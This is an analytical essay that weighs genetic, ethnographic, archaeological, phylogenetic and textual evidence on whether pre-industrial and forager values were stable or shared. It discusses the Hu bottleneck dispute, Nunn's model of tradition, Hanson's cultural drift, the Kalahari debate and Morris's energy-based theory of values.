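The most severe crash that geneticists have proposed came long before our species existed. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023), by a team led by Wangjie Hu, used the genomes of 3,154 living people to estimate how many ancestors they had at different times. It concluded that only about 1,280 breeding individuals were alive between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The whole population would have been larger, because this figure counts only people who passed on their genes, as the Natural History Museum explains in *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*.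 Robson and Robalino probably mean this crash when they argue that rare disasters shaped human patience.

The method relies on how many genetic variants are rare and how many are common among living people. Different population histories can produce nearly the same pattern. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) argue in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya* that the crash is an artefact. Hu's team found it in the ancestry of African populations but not of others. The two groups shared nearly all their ancestors until less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should appear in both.

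Deng and colleagues then simulated genomes from a population history with only a mild decline. FitCoal, the method Hu's team had used, falsely showed a sharp crash, while two other methods recovered the mild decline. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, also found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it.

Hu's colleagues replied in July 2026. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), they now find no significant difference between African and non-African populations, which would answer Deng and colleagues' first objection. They also simulated genomes from a history that included the crash. FitCoal detected the crash, but mushi, the method Deng and colleagues had used to design their alternative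 history, did not. FitCoal can therefore find a real crash, but Deng and colleagues had shown that it can also find one that isn't there. Hu's colleagues also cite a gap in the African fossil record from about the time of the proposed crash.

Even if the bottleneck was real, we could infer little from it about equilibrium. A population that stayed small for 117,000 years might have been stable, and the bottleneck can't be the reason foragers still hadn't filled the earth hundreds of thousands of years later.

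### Genes since the ice age

Ancient DNA gives a much clearer picture of the last 10,000 years. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* describes research led by the geneticists Ali Akbari and David Reich, published in April 2026. Their team compared the DNA of nearly 16,000 ancient people from Europe and parts of the Middle East with that of 6,438 modern people. Earlier work on ancient DNA had found only about 21 cases in which selection steadily favoured one version of a gene. The team found 479, and also found that selection sped up after people began farming.

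So people's genes were still changing before industry. This partly supports Dearnaley, since selection should speed up when people leave the environment that suits them. But it also suggests that people partly adapted to the new environment, so medieval farmers were not genetically the same as Stone Age foragers. Selection sometimes reversed direction. Genetic variants now linked to tuberculosis and multiple sclerosis became more common for a time and then less common, which suggests that the traits suited to the environment kept changing.

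The team attributes only about 2% of changes in gene frequency to this kind of selection. Most of the rest presumably came from migration, the mixing of populations and chance. People in one part of Europe were often descended mainly from people who had lived elsewhere a few thousand years earlier, so most of their ancestors had not spent all that time adapting to local conditions.

The results are very little help in working out how preferences changed. Some of the favoured variants are linked today to scores on intelligence tests, years of schooling or household income, and others to a lower risk of schizophrenia or smoking. But tobacco reached Europe only in the sixteenth century, so smoking can't explain why a variant spread for thousands of years before that. A variant can also affect several traits, or spread because it sits next to a useful gene. Nobody knows whether any of these changes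 made people more patient, more generous or more willing to obey a chief. The findings also cover only one part of the world.

### When it pays to follow tradition

Customs can change faster than genes, so tradition might have kept people in balance with their environment even if their genes lagged behind. *History as evolution*, by the economist Nathan Nunn, presents a simple model of when this works. In the model, a camp can live by fishing or hunting, and conditions determine which is better. Each person chooses once in a lifetime. The right choice is worth β and the wrong one −β. In each generation, conditions are redrawn with probability Δ, and the new conditions are equally likely to favour fishing or hunting.

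Some people find out which choice is right, at a cost of κ, and so end up with β − κ. Traditionalists, who make up a share *x* of the camp, pay nothing and copy a random member of the previous generation. A traditionalist who copies someone who investigated will be right if conditions haven't been redrawn since, which has probability (1 − *x*)(1 − Δ). She may instead copy a traditionalist who copied an investigator, which works if there has been no redraw for two generations. That has probability *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − Δ)². If there has been a redraw, she is as likely to be right as wrong, so her average payoff is zero. Adding up all the possible chains of copying gives:

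*traditionalist's average payoff = β(1 − x)(1 − Δ) / [1 − x(1 − Δ)]*

The more traditionalists there are, the less anyone gains by copying, because fewer people have checked the facts recently. The two types do equally well when:

*x = (κ − Δβ) / [κ(1 − Δ)]*

For example, suppose the right choice adds 10 to a person's payoff and finding out which choice is right subtracts 4. If the chance of a redraw is 10% per generation, about 83% of people will be traditionalists. The share falls to 63% when the chance is 20%, to 36% when it is 30%, and to zero when it is 40%.

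The model supports one part of the equilibrium claim, because people in it come to agree when conditions stay stable for a long time. If conditions change in a camp where 83% of people follow tradition, only the 17% who investigate will switch in the first generation. About half of the camp will have switched after four generations and 84% after ten. If nothing else changes, almost everyone eventually makes the same choice. But the model assumes that the same choice is best for everyone. It therefore shows how people come to agree about means when their interests already coincide, and doesn't apply to conflicts such as a mother and her toddler disagreeing about weaning.

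As long as both types are present in this model, everyone averages β − κ, or 6 in the example, however often conditions change, so stability doesn't make anyone better off. For traditionalists to average 6, one in five must be following a custom that is wrong for current conditions. Nunn points out that real traditions have a further benefit, because each generation can improve on what earlier ones learned.

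Stability doesn't favour careful reasoning either. In *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (2022), Nunn suggests that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, may help people benefit from tradition, because they benefit by trusting it rather than checking it. If he is right, a stable environment would have rewarded people who ignored some of the evidence against their customs.

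Nunn and the economist Paola Giuliano tested the model's prediction that people value tradition more where the environment has been stable. They used reconstructions of past climate and the historical locations of ethnic groups to estimate how much conditions had varied from one generation to the next. Nunn reports that people whose ancestors had more stable climates say tradition is more important to them, and that their customs have changed less. The same is true of the descendants of immigrants to the United States, so the cause is less likely to be the country where people live now. Other differences between the groups could still explain these results. If the finding is right, past societies differed in how close they were to equilibrium, and this led them to disagree about the value of tradition.

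Barilla and Bhargava (2026), in *Ancestral Origins of Environmental (In)attention*, find that people whose ancestors had either very regular or very erratic climates care most about the environment, and those in between care least. Their main survey covers 157,142 people in 78 countries. They used the language each person speaks at home to identify an ancestral group, then estimated how far that group's climate strayed from normal between 1600 and 1920. The groups' traditional stories show the same U-shaped pattern.

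Barilla and Bhargava explain that attention to nature is most useful in two kinds of climate. In a regular climate, people can fine-tune their farming or fishing to normal conditions, and in an erratic one they need to prepare for disaster. In climates between these extremes, neither is as useful. People can therefore come to care about nature for opposite reasons, so holding this value in common doesn't imply that they have the same history.

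Their theory also implies that a well-adapted culture can hold false beliefs. Suppose attention to nature is worth 2 in a normal year and 8 in an extreme one, and the two kinds of year are equally common. People must choose how much attention to give before they know what the year will bring, so only the average, 5, matters. A culture that thinks attention is always worth 5 does just as well as one that knows the true values. But if both move to a place where only one year in ten is extreme, the average falls to 2.6, and only the culture that knows the true values will adjust correctly. In the survey, the U-shape is indeed weaker among people who now live in a climate unlike that of their ancestors. However, language is a rough guide to ancestry, especially for families that have switched languages.

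### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson's account of the past depends more on competition between cultures than on the wisdom of any one of them. *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car on a winding road, which will eventually crash if the driver goes too fast or reacts too slowly. He argues that a culture stays adapted if there are enough different cultures and strong enough selection among them, compared with how fast the environment changes and how fast customs drift for other reasons.

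Hanson says conditions were good three hundred years ago. The world's population doubled only about once every thousand years, which matches the growth rate of 0.07% a year that Gurven and Davison give. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, all reluctant to change and exposed to war, famine and disease. When one adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it.

Each of these conditions has since reversed. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years. Peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture that elites everywhere share. People admire activists who change customs for reasons unrelated to survival, and cultures rarely die. Technology and business still improve, because individuals and firms can try new things and copy what works. But a couple can't easily change norms about marriage or status on their own,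 and Hanson thinks such norms have been drifting in harmful directions. His main example is falling birth rates.

Hanson agrees with the equilibrium claim that something went wrong with modernity, but he thinks people's values differed enormously before industry and have since become too similar. Manheim thinks abundance made people want different things, whereas Hanson thinks it helped create a world in which elites want the same things. Both may be partly right, since people could agree more about marriage and democracy while disagreeing more about music and food.

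In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson adds that many modern values are a return to those of foragers. He says farming required people to accept hierarchy, hard work and religious discipline, and now that they are rich and safe they can go back to equality, leisure and talking things over. If so, abundance has brought people closer to the forager baseline, and pre-industrial farming societies were the departure from it. To test this, Hanson asked three AI language models to list cultural changes in the West and sort them by whether they moved toward forager or farmer ways. Of the changes in the last century that the models could classify, 89% were toward forager ways. This is weak evidence, because the models chose and judged the changes themselves and may well have been trained on earlier writing about the theory. A reader also asked how Hanson knows that people before farming were equal.

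Hanson's forecast is less certain than his diagnosis. He expects population to fall, innovation to stop, and small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, to inherit the world. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a largely sympathetic essay by someone who had interviewed Hanson, considers the prediction about innovation the weakest part of his case. It quotes Robert Boyd's view that universities and other specialised institutions have made progress depend less on population size. It also points out a tension between wanting to save the parts of modern culture that natural selection would remove and blaming that sort of resistance for the problem, as Hanson does.

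Even in the past Hanson describes, many people would have lived in badly adapted cultures. Suppose there are 1,000 valleys, and each century ten of them adopt a custom that will eventually destroy them. If such a valley lasts 500 years on average before its neighbours take over, 50 valleys will have such a custom at any time. The region as a whole can stay adapted, but only because neighbours keep replacing the cultures that fail.

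Selection among cultures also depends partly on chance. Gurven and Davison cite simulations in which a band of foragers lasts 533 years on average before ordinary ups and downs in its numbers wipe it out. If many bands died out through bad luck, some good customs would have disappeared with them and some bad ones would have survived by luck.

### Useful and harmful customs

The anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued in *Sick Societies* (1992) that small-scale societies often keep beliefs and practices that harm their members, sometimes for a very long time. He thought his colleagues were too quick to assume that a custom that lasts must be useful. One of his examples is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland after the last ice age. Over thousands of years, its people stopped eating fish and making bone tools, although fish were plentiful and the tools would have helped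 them sew warm clothes.

Joseph Henrich, who ran the first ultimatum game among the Machiguenga, gives a contrasting example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon live largely on bitter manioc, a root that contains poisonous cyanide compounds. Women scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but small amounts of poison would remain and do serious damage over many years. A woman who skipped the tedious steps would therefore see no reason to resume them. When the Portuguese took manioc to Africa in the seventeenth century, they didn't take the method of preparing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem there.

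Nunn gives similar examples. People in much of Latin America boil maize with limestone or ash. This prevents pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin, although nobody knew this when the custom arose. The Naskapi of eastern Canada put a caribou shoulder blade in a fire and used the cracks to decide where to hunt. Caribou learn to avoid places where hunters go regularly, and people are bad at acting randomly, so the bone helped the hunters be unpredictable.

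These cases show that a custom can be useful even if its followers can't explain why, but writers choose examples that turned out well, so the cases don't show that most customs are useful. A fair test would pick customs without knowing their effects. A study of 4,578 meat recipes from 36 countries comes closer to this, and found that cooks in hot climates use more of the spices that kill microbes. That may be partly because more spices grow in hot countries.

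The two sides disagree less than their examples suggest. Henrich has argued that the Tasmanians lost skills because their population was too small. When people copy a difficult skill, most do it slightly worse than their teacher, and in a small population there may be nobody good enough to make up for the losses. Tasmania also fits Hanson's theory, since an isolated island had no outside rivals to displace people with worse customs. A harmful custom among people with many competitors would be harder for Hanson to explain, unless it was new.

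The Fore of Papua New Guinea had such a custom. They ate their dead relatives at funerals, which spread kuru, a fatal brain disease that killed mostly women and children. The Fore had plenty of neighbours, but they had apparently practised the custom for only a few generations when colonial authorities suppressed it in the 1950s, so nobody knows whether it would have lasted.

Usefulness also depends on who benefits. A custom that makes a village better at war may help it survive while killing many of its young men. An outsider who knew only that the village had lasted for centuries could infer very little about whether the young men wanted to fight.

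### Adapted, stable and consistent

Adaptation, stable values and consistent preferences can each occur without the others, but some arguments for the equilibrium claim infer stable values from adaptation, and consistent preferences from stable values. The Tasmanians' avoidance of fish was stable for thousands of years but may not have been adaptive. The Natufians stayed adapted by changing how they lived, giving up village life when the climate turned cold.

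Consistency is separate from both. If Hanson is right about falling birth rates, a couple who consistently want a small family are badly adapted. The Naskapi had a lasting custom of reading cracks in bone to decide where to hunt caribou. It was well adapted, but it would have made their choices look inconsistent. If the cracks were truly random and an observer had watched the hunters choose between each pair of three valleys, their choices would have formed a cycle a quarter of the time. The hunters could have had a consistent preference for more meat, but the observer couldn't have learned it from where they went.

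## Reconstructing past values from living peoples

Outsiders could watch the Naskapi hunt, but most of the human past had no outside observers. Researchers have to infer what people valued before writing from living peoples, excavated objects, or the pattern of customs among related groups.

The most common method is ethnographic analogy, which treats a living people as a model of a past one. For example, the Hadza forage and share their meat, so people in the Pleistocene, who also foraged, probably shared meat too. This inference works only if the Hadza share because they forage. The !Kung smoke tobacco, but nobody infers that Pleistocene Africans did, because we know tobacco reached Africa from the Americas. Values are harder to trace, and a visitor can't easily tell which ones a people inherited and which they picked up from neighbours.

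### The Kalahari debate

The !Kung, one of the San peoples of southern Africa, became the usual stand-ins for Pleistocene foragers after Richard Lee and others described them in the 1960s and 1970s. In the 1980s several archaeologists and anthropologists, including Edwin Wilmsen and James Denbow, argued that this was a mistake. Excavations had shown that farmers and herders with iron tools lived in parts of the Kalahari by about AD 500, and some foragers' camps contained goods from them. Many nineteenth-century visitors described San who lived almost as serfs of black overlords. Wilmsen suggested that the San had no classes because they were themselves the lowest class of a larger society. Carmel Schrire asked whether foragers in general share food because of their dealings with outsiders, in which case their sharing would not be evidence of how people lived in the Pleistocene.

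Solway and Lee (1990), in *Foragers, Genuine or Spurious?*, accept that farmers arrived early but deny that trading with them meant submitting to them. They compare two San groups about 700 km apart. Around Dutlwe, in the south, San had lived among the Kgalagadi, a Bantu-speaking people, for at least 200 years. At first the San and the Kgalagadi both lived mainly by hunting and gathering. Later the Kgalagadi acquired cattle, ploughs and private wells, and their herds and fields left less wild food. By the 1950s the San worked for them as casual labourers. In 1887 a colonial officer had called the San of this region "slaves pure and simple", but he also reported that they had no fixed home and moved about in search of melons and roots. Solway and Lee point out that slaves would have been working for the Kgalagadi instead.

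Dobe, in the north, was Lee's field site. It lies behind a waterless belt 70 to 200 km wide, and herders didn't settle there until the 1920s. When Wilmsen excavated a site in the area, he found 348 pieces of pottery at the surface, 32 in the next half metre and four in the half metre below that. Solway and Lee take such finds as signs of occasional trade. They also describe the drought of 1964, when the herders' crops failed and their cows stopped giving milk. The !Kung managed without obvious hardship, and women from the herding families gathered wild food alongside them.

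In a comment published with Solway and Lee's article, Denbow answered that the surveys of Dobe were almost twenty years old. The archaeologists had assumed that early farmers were never there, and had searched around waterholes and dunes instead of in the hills about 15 km away, where the soil was better for farming.

Solway and Lee make a good case that the Dobe !Kung could support themselves in the 1960s. But people who feed themselves can still adopt new values or lose old ones. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, report that !Kung leaders seem to have lost authority after Bantu-speaking herders arrived in the 1920s and state-backed headmen took control of the land. An observer in 1928 wrote that a !Kung leader had considerable influence, but an anthropologist in the 1950s found leaders who mostly voiced what the group had already agreed.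 Customs varied, and the two may have seen different areas. If leadership did decline, some of the equality that Lee observed was only about forty years old.

Contact with other societies can even lead people to live by foraging. The Penan of Borneo once seemed extremely primitive, but their wandering may have been a good way to collect rattan, beeswax and edible birds' nests for Chinese traders. Marlowe (2005), in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, thinks researchers can work out how climate, plants and animals made Pleistocene foragers different from recent ones, but he considers contact with farmers a greater challenge because it can change foragers' culture quickly.

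### Whether surviving foragers live in unusual places

Farmers may also have taken the best land, leaving foragers only deserts, forests and the Arctic. Living foragers would then be a poor sample of past foragers even without outside influence.

Cunningham, Worthington and colleagues tested this in *Do modern hunter-gatherers live in marginal habitats?*, using satellite data on 186 pre-industrial societies. They measured net primary productivity, the yearly plant growth beyond what the plants themselves use up, in grams of carbon per square metre. In an earlier test that they describe, 36 foraging societies averaged 600 and 150 other societies averaged 737, but productivity varied so much within each group that the difference could be due to chance. In their own analysis, which allowed for latitude, rainfall and other factors, they found no significant difference between foragers and farmers.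 Herders had the poorest land.

The !Kung, the people most often used as a model of the past, were an exception. Their habitat was only about a third as productive as the analysis predicted for foragers at that latitude.

Medupe, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?*, found that foragers as a whole had significantly less productive habitats than farmers, contrary to the earlier studies. They used a much larger database and counted people as foragers if farming provided less than 16% of their living, rather than the earlier studies' 10%. The result also held in the smaller sample from the earlier studies, so the definition of a forager seems to matter as much as the number of societies.

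Both teams doubt that productivity is the right measure. A rainforest produces a lot of plant matter, but most of it is wood and leaves that people can't eat. Singh and Glowacki add that the first two studies left out industrial societies, which now occupy the valleys of the Nile, the Ganges and the Yangtze. Foragers once had such places to themselves. An average across the remaining land can't show how those foragers lived, and they may have lived very differently from the !Kung.

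### Whether early societies were small and equal

The usual picture of early human society, which Singh and Glowacki call the nomadic-egalitarian model, comes from *Man the Hunter*, the 1966 conference at which Sahlins called foragers affluent. In this model, people lived in mobile bands of a few dozen until about 12,000 years ago. They owned and stored little and cooperated mostly within the band, and adults of the same age and sex were roughly equal.

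According to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, such bands could stay equal because people used gossip, teasing and sometimes joint violence against anyone who tried to dominate the rest. On this account, some people wanted to dominate, so equality could have been a standoff between people with opposing wishes rather than a preference everyone shared.

Boehm based his reconstruction on recent foragers he considered suitable models for the Late Pleistocene (about 129,000 to 11,700 years ago). He left out foragers who lived in settled, unequal communities, so his sample can't show that such communities were absent then.

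Singh and Glowacki argue that large, settled or unequal groups were probably common among past foragers. The Calusa of Florida, for example, grew almost no food, but when the Spanish met them in the sixteenth century, they had a hereditary ruler, full-time soldiers and priests, and 50 to 60 villages in an area larger than Switzerland. Settled foragers usually lived where food was plentiful, concentrated and reliable, most often beside water. People were systematically collecting shellfish in southern Africa by about 160,000 years ago, and Singh and Glowacki list 27 African sites dated to between 130,000 and 40,000 years ago where people used rich and dependable foods. They infer that some of these people also lived in large, settled or unequal groups.

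Such groups could have included many people even if they occupied little land. Suppose 499 districts of equal size each have 16 foragers per 100 square kilometres, the highest density recorded for the !Kung, and one coastal district of the same size has 2,500, the density of the most crowded foragers in New Guinea. The coastal district would then have 24% of the total population.

This argument also relies on analogy, but it projects a rule linking food to social life into the past, instead of one people's whole way of life. Researchers can check such a rule against many known cases. Singh and Glowacki list settled or partly settled foragers from 34 regions, and report marked inequality in 17 of them. Only five of the 34 cases date from before the end of the ice age, the oldest from about 29,000 years ago. Of the eight African cases, just one shows inequality, and it is less than 5,000 years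 old. Archaeologists have done less work in Africa than in Europe, and the sea has risen about 120 metres since the coldest part of the last ice age, covering many places where coastal people would have lived. These are good reasons to expect gaps in the evidence, but they don't show what the unrecorded societies were like. Singh and Glowacki have shown that early societies could have varied widely and probably did.

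If they are right, there was no single forager way of life to serve as a baseline. It is less clear how much people's values differed. One explanation of inequality among foragers is that a family gains control of a good fishing place and demands service from everyone else, who may not approve but submit as long as leaving would be worse. In a desert, the same people might live as equals because nobody could control the food and use it to demand service.

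The same people could also live under different rules at different times of year. Some Arctic peoples lived in small, mobile camps in summer and large, crowded villages in winter. On the North American plains, military societies kept order during buffalo hunts. Wengrow and Graeber argue in *Farewell to the childhood of man* that ice-age foragers deliberately alternated between hierarchy and equality in this way. A visitor who stayed for only one season could have misjudged what these peoples valued.

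### What graves and engravings can show

The best physical evidence of ice-age inequality comes from graves. At Sungir in Russia, Arene Candide in Italy and a few other European sites, people buried some of the dead with ivory objects, pierced deer teeth and other goods that were rare or took great skill to make. Many of them were children. Archaeologists often read rich child burials as a sign of inherited rank, since children have had little time to earn status. But these sites are less than about 35,000 years old, and specialists still disagree about how to interpret the burials.

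A grave of this kind shows a preference in the economist's sense, because someone gave up a great deal of work or wealth to fill it, but we can't tell whose preference it was. Parents may have been grieving, a chief may have been displaying power, or a whole camp may have feared an unusual child's ghost. Others in the camp may have thought the ivory should go to the living.

Pictures are no easier to interpret. *Male Homosexual Preference* collects the prehistoric finds that writers repeatedly cite as evidence of sexual desire between men, along with criticisms of them. One is a rock engraving of two human figures at Bardal in Norway. An engraver might carve such a scene to record a desire, a ritual, a myth or an insult, and the engraving would look the same in each case.

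Archaeologists can be more certain about what people ate, how far they carried stone and how large their houses were than about what they valued. They can sometimes infer a custom from this evidence. *Identifying post-marital residence patterns in prehistory*, for example, examines whether house size can show where couples lived after marriage, but excavation cannot show whether the couples were happy with the arrangement.

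### Family trees of customs

Cultural phylogenetics uses a method from evolutionary biology. Researchers build a family tree of peoples. Populations that share many genetic mutations probably separated recently, and so did languages that share many changes in their words. The researchers then mark each living people's custom at the tip of its branch and infer what the common ancestors probably did.

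The simplest way to reconstruct a past value is parsimony, which means choosing the history with the fewest changes. Suppose people A branched off first, and B and C separated later. If A and B arrange their children's marriages and C does not, the most parsimonious history is that their common ancestors arranged marriages too, because this requires only one change, in C. If the ancestors had let young people choose their own spouses, A and B would each have had to change separately.

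Other methods use probabilities. Suppose two peoples descend from the same ancestors, both arrange marriages, and a custom has a 10% chance of changing along each branch. If the ancestors arranged marriages, the chance that both descendants still do is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the ancestors didn't, the chance that both descendants changed is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The evidence therefore favours ancestral arranged marriage by 81 to 1. With a 40% chance of change, the ratio would be only 0.36 to 0.16, or about 2 to 1. With a 50% chance, it would be 1 to 1, and the living peoples' customs would be no evidence of what their ancestors did.

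Walker, Hill and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary History of Hunter-Gatherer Marriage Practices*, applied these methods to foragers. They started from a survey of 190 foraging societies. In 85% of them, parents or other close relatives arranged most marriages. The researchers could match only some of these societies to suitable DNA, so their tree had 15 tips, seven of which each combined several peoples with the same customs. The DNA was mitochondrial, inherited only from the mother. Because it could fit more than one tree, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 possible trees.

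| Custom | Earliest modern humans | First people to leave Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives arrange marriages | Unclear | Yes |
| The husband's side gives goods or work to the wife's family | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer than 20% of men have more than one wife | Yes | Yes |

Only parsimony gave a definite answer in the unclear case, and it favoured free courtship. Walker and colleagues conclude that arranged marriage is at least 50,000 years old. At least 97% of the trees supported each definite answer, but that share is not the probability that the answer is true, because all 1,000 trees used the same 15 tips and the same assumption that peoples inherited their customs along with their DNA.

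The uncertainty about whether the earliest humans arranged marriages comes from differences among four African peoples. The Mbuti, the Hadza and the G/wi let young people court, while the !Kung arrange marriages. Walker and colleagues suspect that the first three also arranged marriages until pressure from more powerful neighbours made them stop. They may be right, but their explanation raises the same problem as the Kalahari debate. Nobody can use these peoples' customs to reconstruct the past without first deciding how much outside contact changed them.

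Customs also pass between peoples who aren't closely related. Marlowe notes that the Mbuti speak only the language of their farming neighbours, so a language tree would group them with the farmers. Walker and colleagues' DNA tree puts them near the root. Neither tree necessarily shows where the Mbuti got their marriage customs. In the example with odds of 81 to 1, if both peoples had copied arranged marriage from the same neighbour, their agreement would not be evidence of what their common ancestors did.

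The method also fails if customs change quickly. Walker and colleagues argue that marriage customs change slowly. If arranged marriage adapted quickly to local conditions, it should vary with climate, mobility or population density, but they found no such link. But customs can also change quickly for political reasons, as leadership among the !Kung may have done.

Language trees have given more varied results among farming peoples. *Identifying post-marital residence patterns in prehistory* reports that early speakers of Austronesian languages, now spoken from Madagascar to Polynesia, probably lived with the wife's relatives after marriage. The first Bantu speakers probably lived with the husband's relatives. A comparison of five language families found no universal order in which residence rules changed. If these reconstructions are right, peoples had different rules about where married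 couples should live long before industrialization.

Old words are a weaker guide to how early families worked. Linguists can sometimes reconstruct what an early people called a mother's brother or a cousin, but *A Phylogenetic Comparative Study of Bantu Kinship Terminology* found limited support for inferring social organisation from such words, since the two didn't change together as closely as the theory predicts.

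Even a perfect reconstruction would recover only a custom, and people can follow customs they dislike, such as arranged marriage. Walker and colleagues cite studies of modern Western families in which parents and children often want different things in a partner, though they caution that ancestral families may have been different. If parents were already choosing their children's partners 50,000 years ago, that may be evidence of an old disagreement between parents and children as much as of an old shared value.

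### How far back each method reaches

The methods recover different things, and those that reach furthest back usually reveal least about what people wanted.

| Method | What it could recover | Approximate reach |
|---|---|---|
| Oral history | People's own reasons for a choice | A century or so |
| Analogy from one living people | Detailed customs and the values people express about them | A few centuries |
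| Archaeology | Diet, and costly acts such as rich burials | 160,000 years for shellfish, 35,000 for rich burials |
| Language trees | Simple customs, such as where couples live | Up to about 10,000 years |
| DNA trees | Simple customs, if peoples inherited them with their genes | 50,000 years or more |
| Rules linking environment to society | The range of societies that were possible | About 130,000 years |

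Analogy from a single people has the shortest time limit that scholars have proposed. *San History and Non-San Historians* argues that nobody can yet connect prehistoric groups to particular historical San peoples, so the study of the San past has to concentrate on the last 300 years. Analogy can go further back when a value appears among foragers of every kind and among farmers and city-dwellers. Surveys find that people almost everywhere approve of helping relatives, so this value can't be merely a reaction to losing land or living in a desert. The inference is less secure for sharing meat equally, because that practice is most typical of the mobile bands whose history is in dispute.

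None of these methods can recover how prehistoric people ranked one value against another. Oral history comes closest, though for a more recent period. Solway and Lee quote !Xamn!a, a !Kung man from the Dobe area who was born around 1900. He recalled that after the European hunters left, his father-in-law suggested, "Let's go to the Tswana, bring their cattle here and drink their milk." The !Kung then looked after the cattle for their Tswana owners and kept hunting. In !Xamn!a's account, the !Kung brought the cattle in because they wanted milk, but an archaeologist who found the bones might have concluded that herders had taken over the land.

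## Reconstructing past values from written records

Writing can preserve people's own reasons far longer than living memory can. Almost four thousand years ago, a man named Nanni sent a clay tablet to a copper merchant in Ur to complain about bad copper and rude treatment, and we can still read what he thought the merchant owed him. Writing is too recent to provide evidence for the forager baseline, but it might support the pre-industrial one. That would require texts from many places and centuries to agree, and to represent more than the few people who could write.

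### Lewis's collection of precepts

The British writer C. S. Lewis collected moral sayings in the appendix to *The Abolition of Man* (1943) and arranged them under eight headings, including duties to parents, duties to children, justice, mercy and good faith. Sayings from Egypt, Babylon, China, India, Greece, Rome and Scandinavia seem to give much the same advice. Lewis called this common morality the Tao, after the Chinese word for "way".

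C. S. Lewis claimed less for the collection of moral sayings in *The Abolition of Man* than some of his readers do. He wrote that he was not a professional historian and had used whatever sources were at hand. He denied that agreement could prove the rules valid. He also thought it arguable that all civilizations descend from a single one, in which case their sayings would not be independent evidence.

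Collecting texts to fit a heading can make people seem to agree when they don't. Suppose 20 civilizations have each left 100 independent statements about mercy to enemies, and only 5% of all statements favour it. A collector would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one merciful saying in any given civilization, and an 89% chance of finding one in all 20. The same texts would make it even easier to argue that every civilization despised mercy.

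Lewis quotes the Hindu *Laws of Manu* against cruelty, for example. The same book prescribes cutting out the tongue of a man of the lowest caste who grossly insults his superiors. The appendix shows that ancient Indians and modern Europeans both condemned cruelty, but not that they disagreed about what was cruel.

Curry and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing their 60 societies first and recording unfavourable judgements as well as favourable ones. Their results suggest that Lewis was right about some broad duties, such as helping one's family. But his collection can't show how much weight each civilization gave these duties or how many people followed them. Teachers may have kept telling sons to obey their fathers because many sons disobeyed.

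### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris argues that values changed with the way people got their energy. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he estimates that foragers typically used less than 10,000 kilocalories per person a day, counting fuel and other uses as well as food. Farmers used roughly 10,000 to 30,000, and Americans in 2000 used about 230,000. He thinks each source of energy favored a different kind of society, and that societies whose values suited it outcompeted the rest.

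Foragers who move often can't accumulate much, and anyone who dislikes a bossy companion can leave. Farmers have to stay near their fields, and they produce more if they divide up the work and accept direction. A farming society that rejected hierarchy might therefore lose to a neighbour whose king could raise a larger army. Fossil fuels then favoured societies that let more people choose their work, use their talents and buy what factories made. In simplified form, Morris's account is:

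| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political hierarchy | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Differences in wealth | Bad | Good | Acceptable within limits |
| Men's power over women | Acceptable | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Acceptable in many disputes | Less acceptable | Rarely acceptable |

Morris combines anthropologists' reports on foragers with archaeology, the writings of farming societies and modern surveys. He estimates that about 10% of people in a typical foraging society were killed by other people, compared with about 5% in farming societies and 0.7% today. Anthropologists could easily miss a rate of 10%, because in a band where one person dies each year, it means one killing a decade.

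The best evidence for the theory is that similar hierarchies arose in places with little or no contact. Egypt, China and the Inca empire all had rulers who claimed a special connection to the gods. But the categories are very broad, and foragers in particular vary widely. Hierarchical foragers such as the Calusa fit the theory only if the concentration of food matters as well as its source. And rates of violent death measure what people did, which may differ from what they approved of.

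If Morris is even roughly right, there were at least two pre-industrial baselines, with opposite values on hierarchy and wealth. Dating moral divergence to 1800, as the comment on Alexander's essay does, implies that a !Kung hunter and a pharaoh's tax collector were morally alike. Both might accept Lewis's general duty of justice, but the hunter would think it just for everyone to get some of the meat, while the tax collector would think it just for the pharaoh to get a large part of the grain.

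### Whether farmers meant what they said

In a response published with Morris's book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects that the values people profess may not be the values they really hold. Rulers who benefit from hierarchy can spread an ideology that supports it. Morris replies that rulers could hardly have fooled most of humanity for ten thousand years.

If speaking up was dangerous, rulers could get public agreement without persuading anyone. A tenant who could lose his land had good reason to praise his lord, whatever he really thought. During the English revolt of 1381, the priest John Ball reportedly asked the rebels who had been a gentleman when Adam dug and Eve spun. We know this mainly from chroniclers who hated the rebels. Without the revolt, the surviving records would make English peasants look much more content with their place.

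In *Fueling Value Change*, a review of Morris's book, Ranalli (2016) doubts that farming societies had one set of values. In Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, India and Persia, warriors from herding peoples made themselves the ruling class. They brought their own values, such as toughness, loyalty and honour, and were much keener on hierarchy and violence than the farmers they ruled. Morris acknowledges that he leaves herders out of his three stages.

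Ranalli also thinks that people everywhere both want power and want to resist domination. This would explain why peasant wars and egalitarian religions kept appearing in societies that supposedly approved of hierarchy, and it fits Boehm's account of how foragers held back would-be leaders. On this view, foraging and farming each favored one side of an old conflict between these desires, and neither foragers nor farmers were unanimous about hierarchy.

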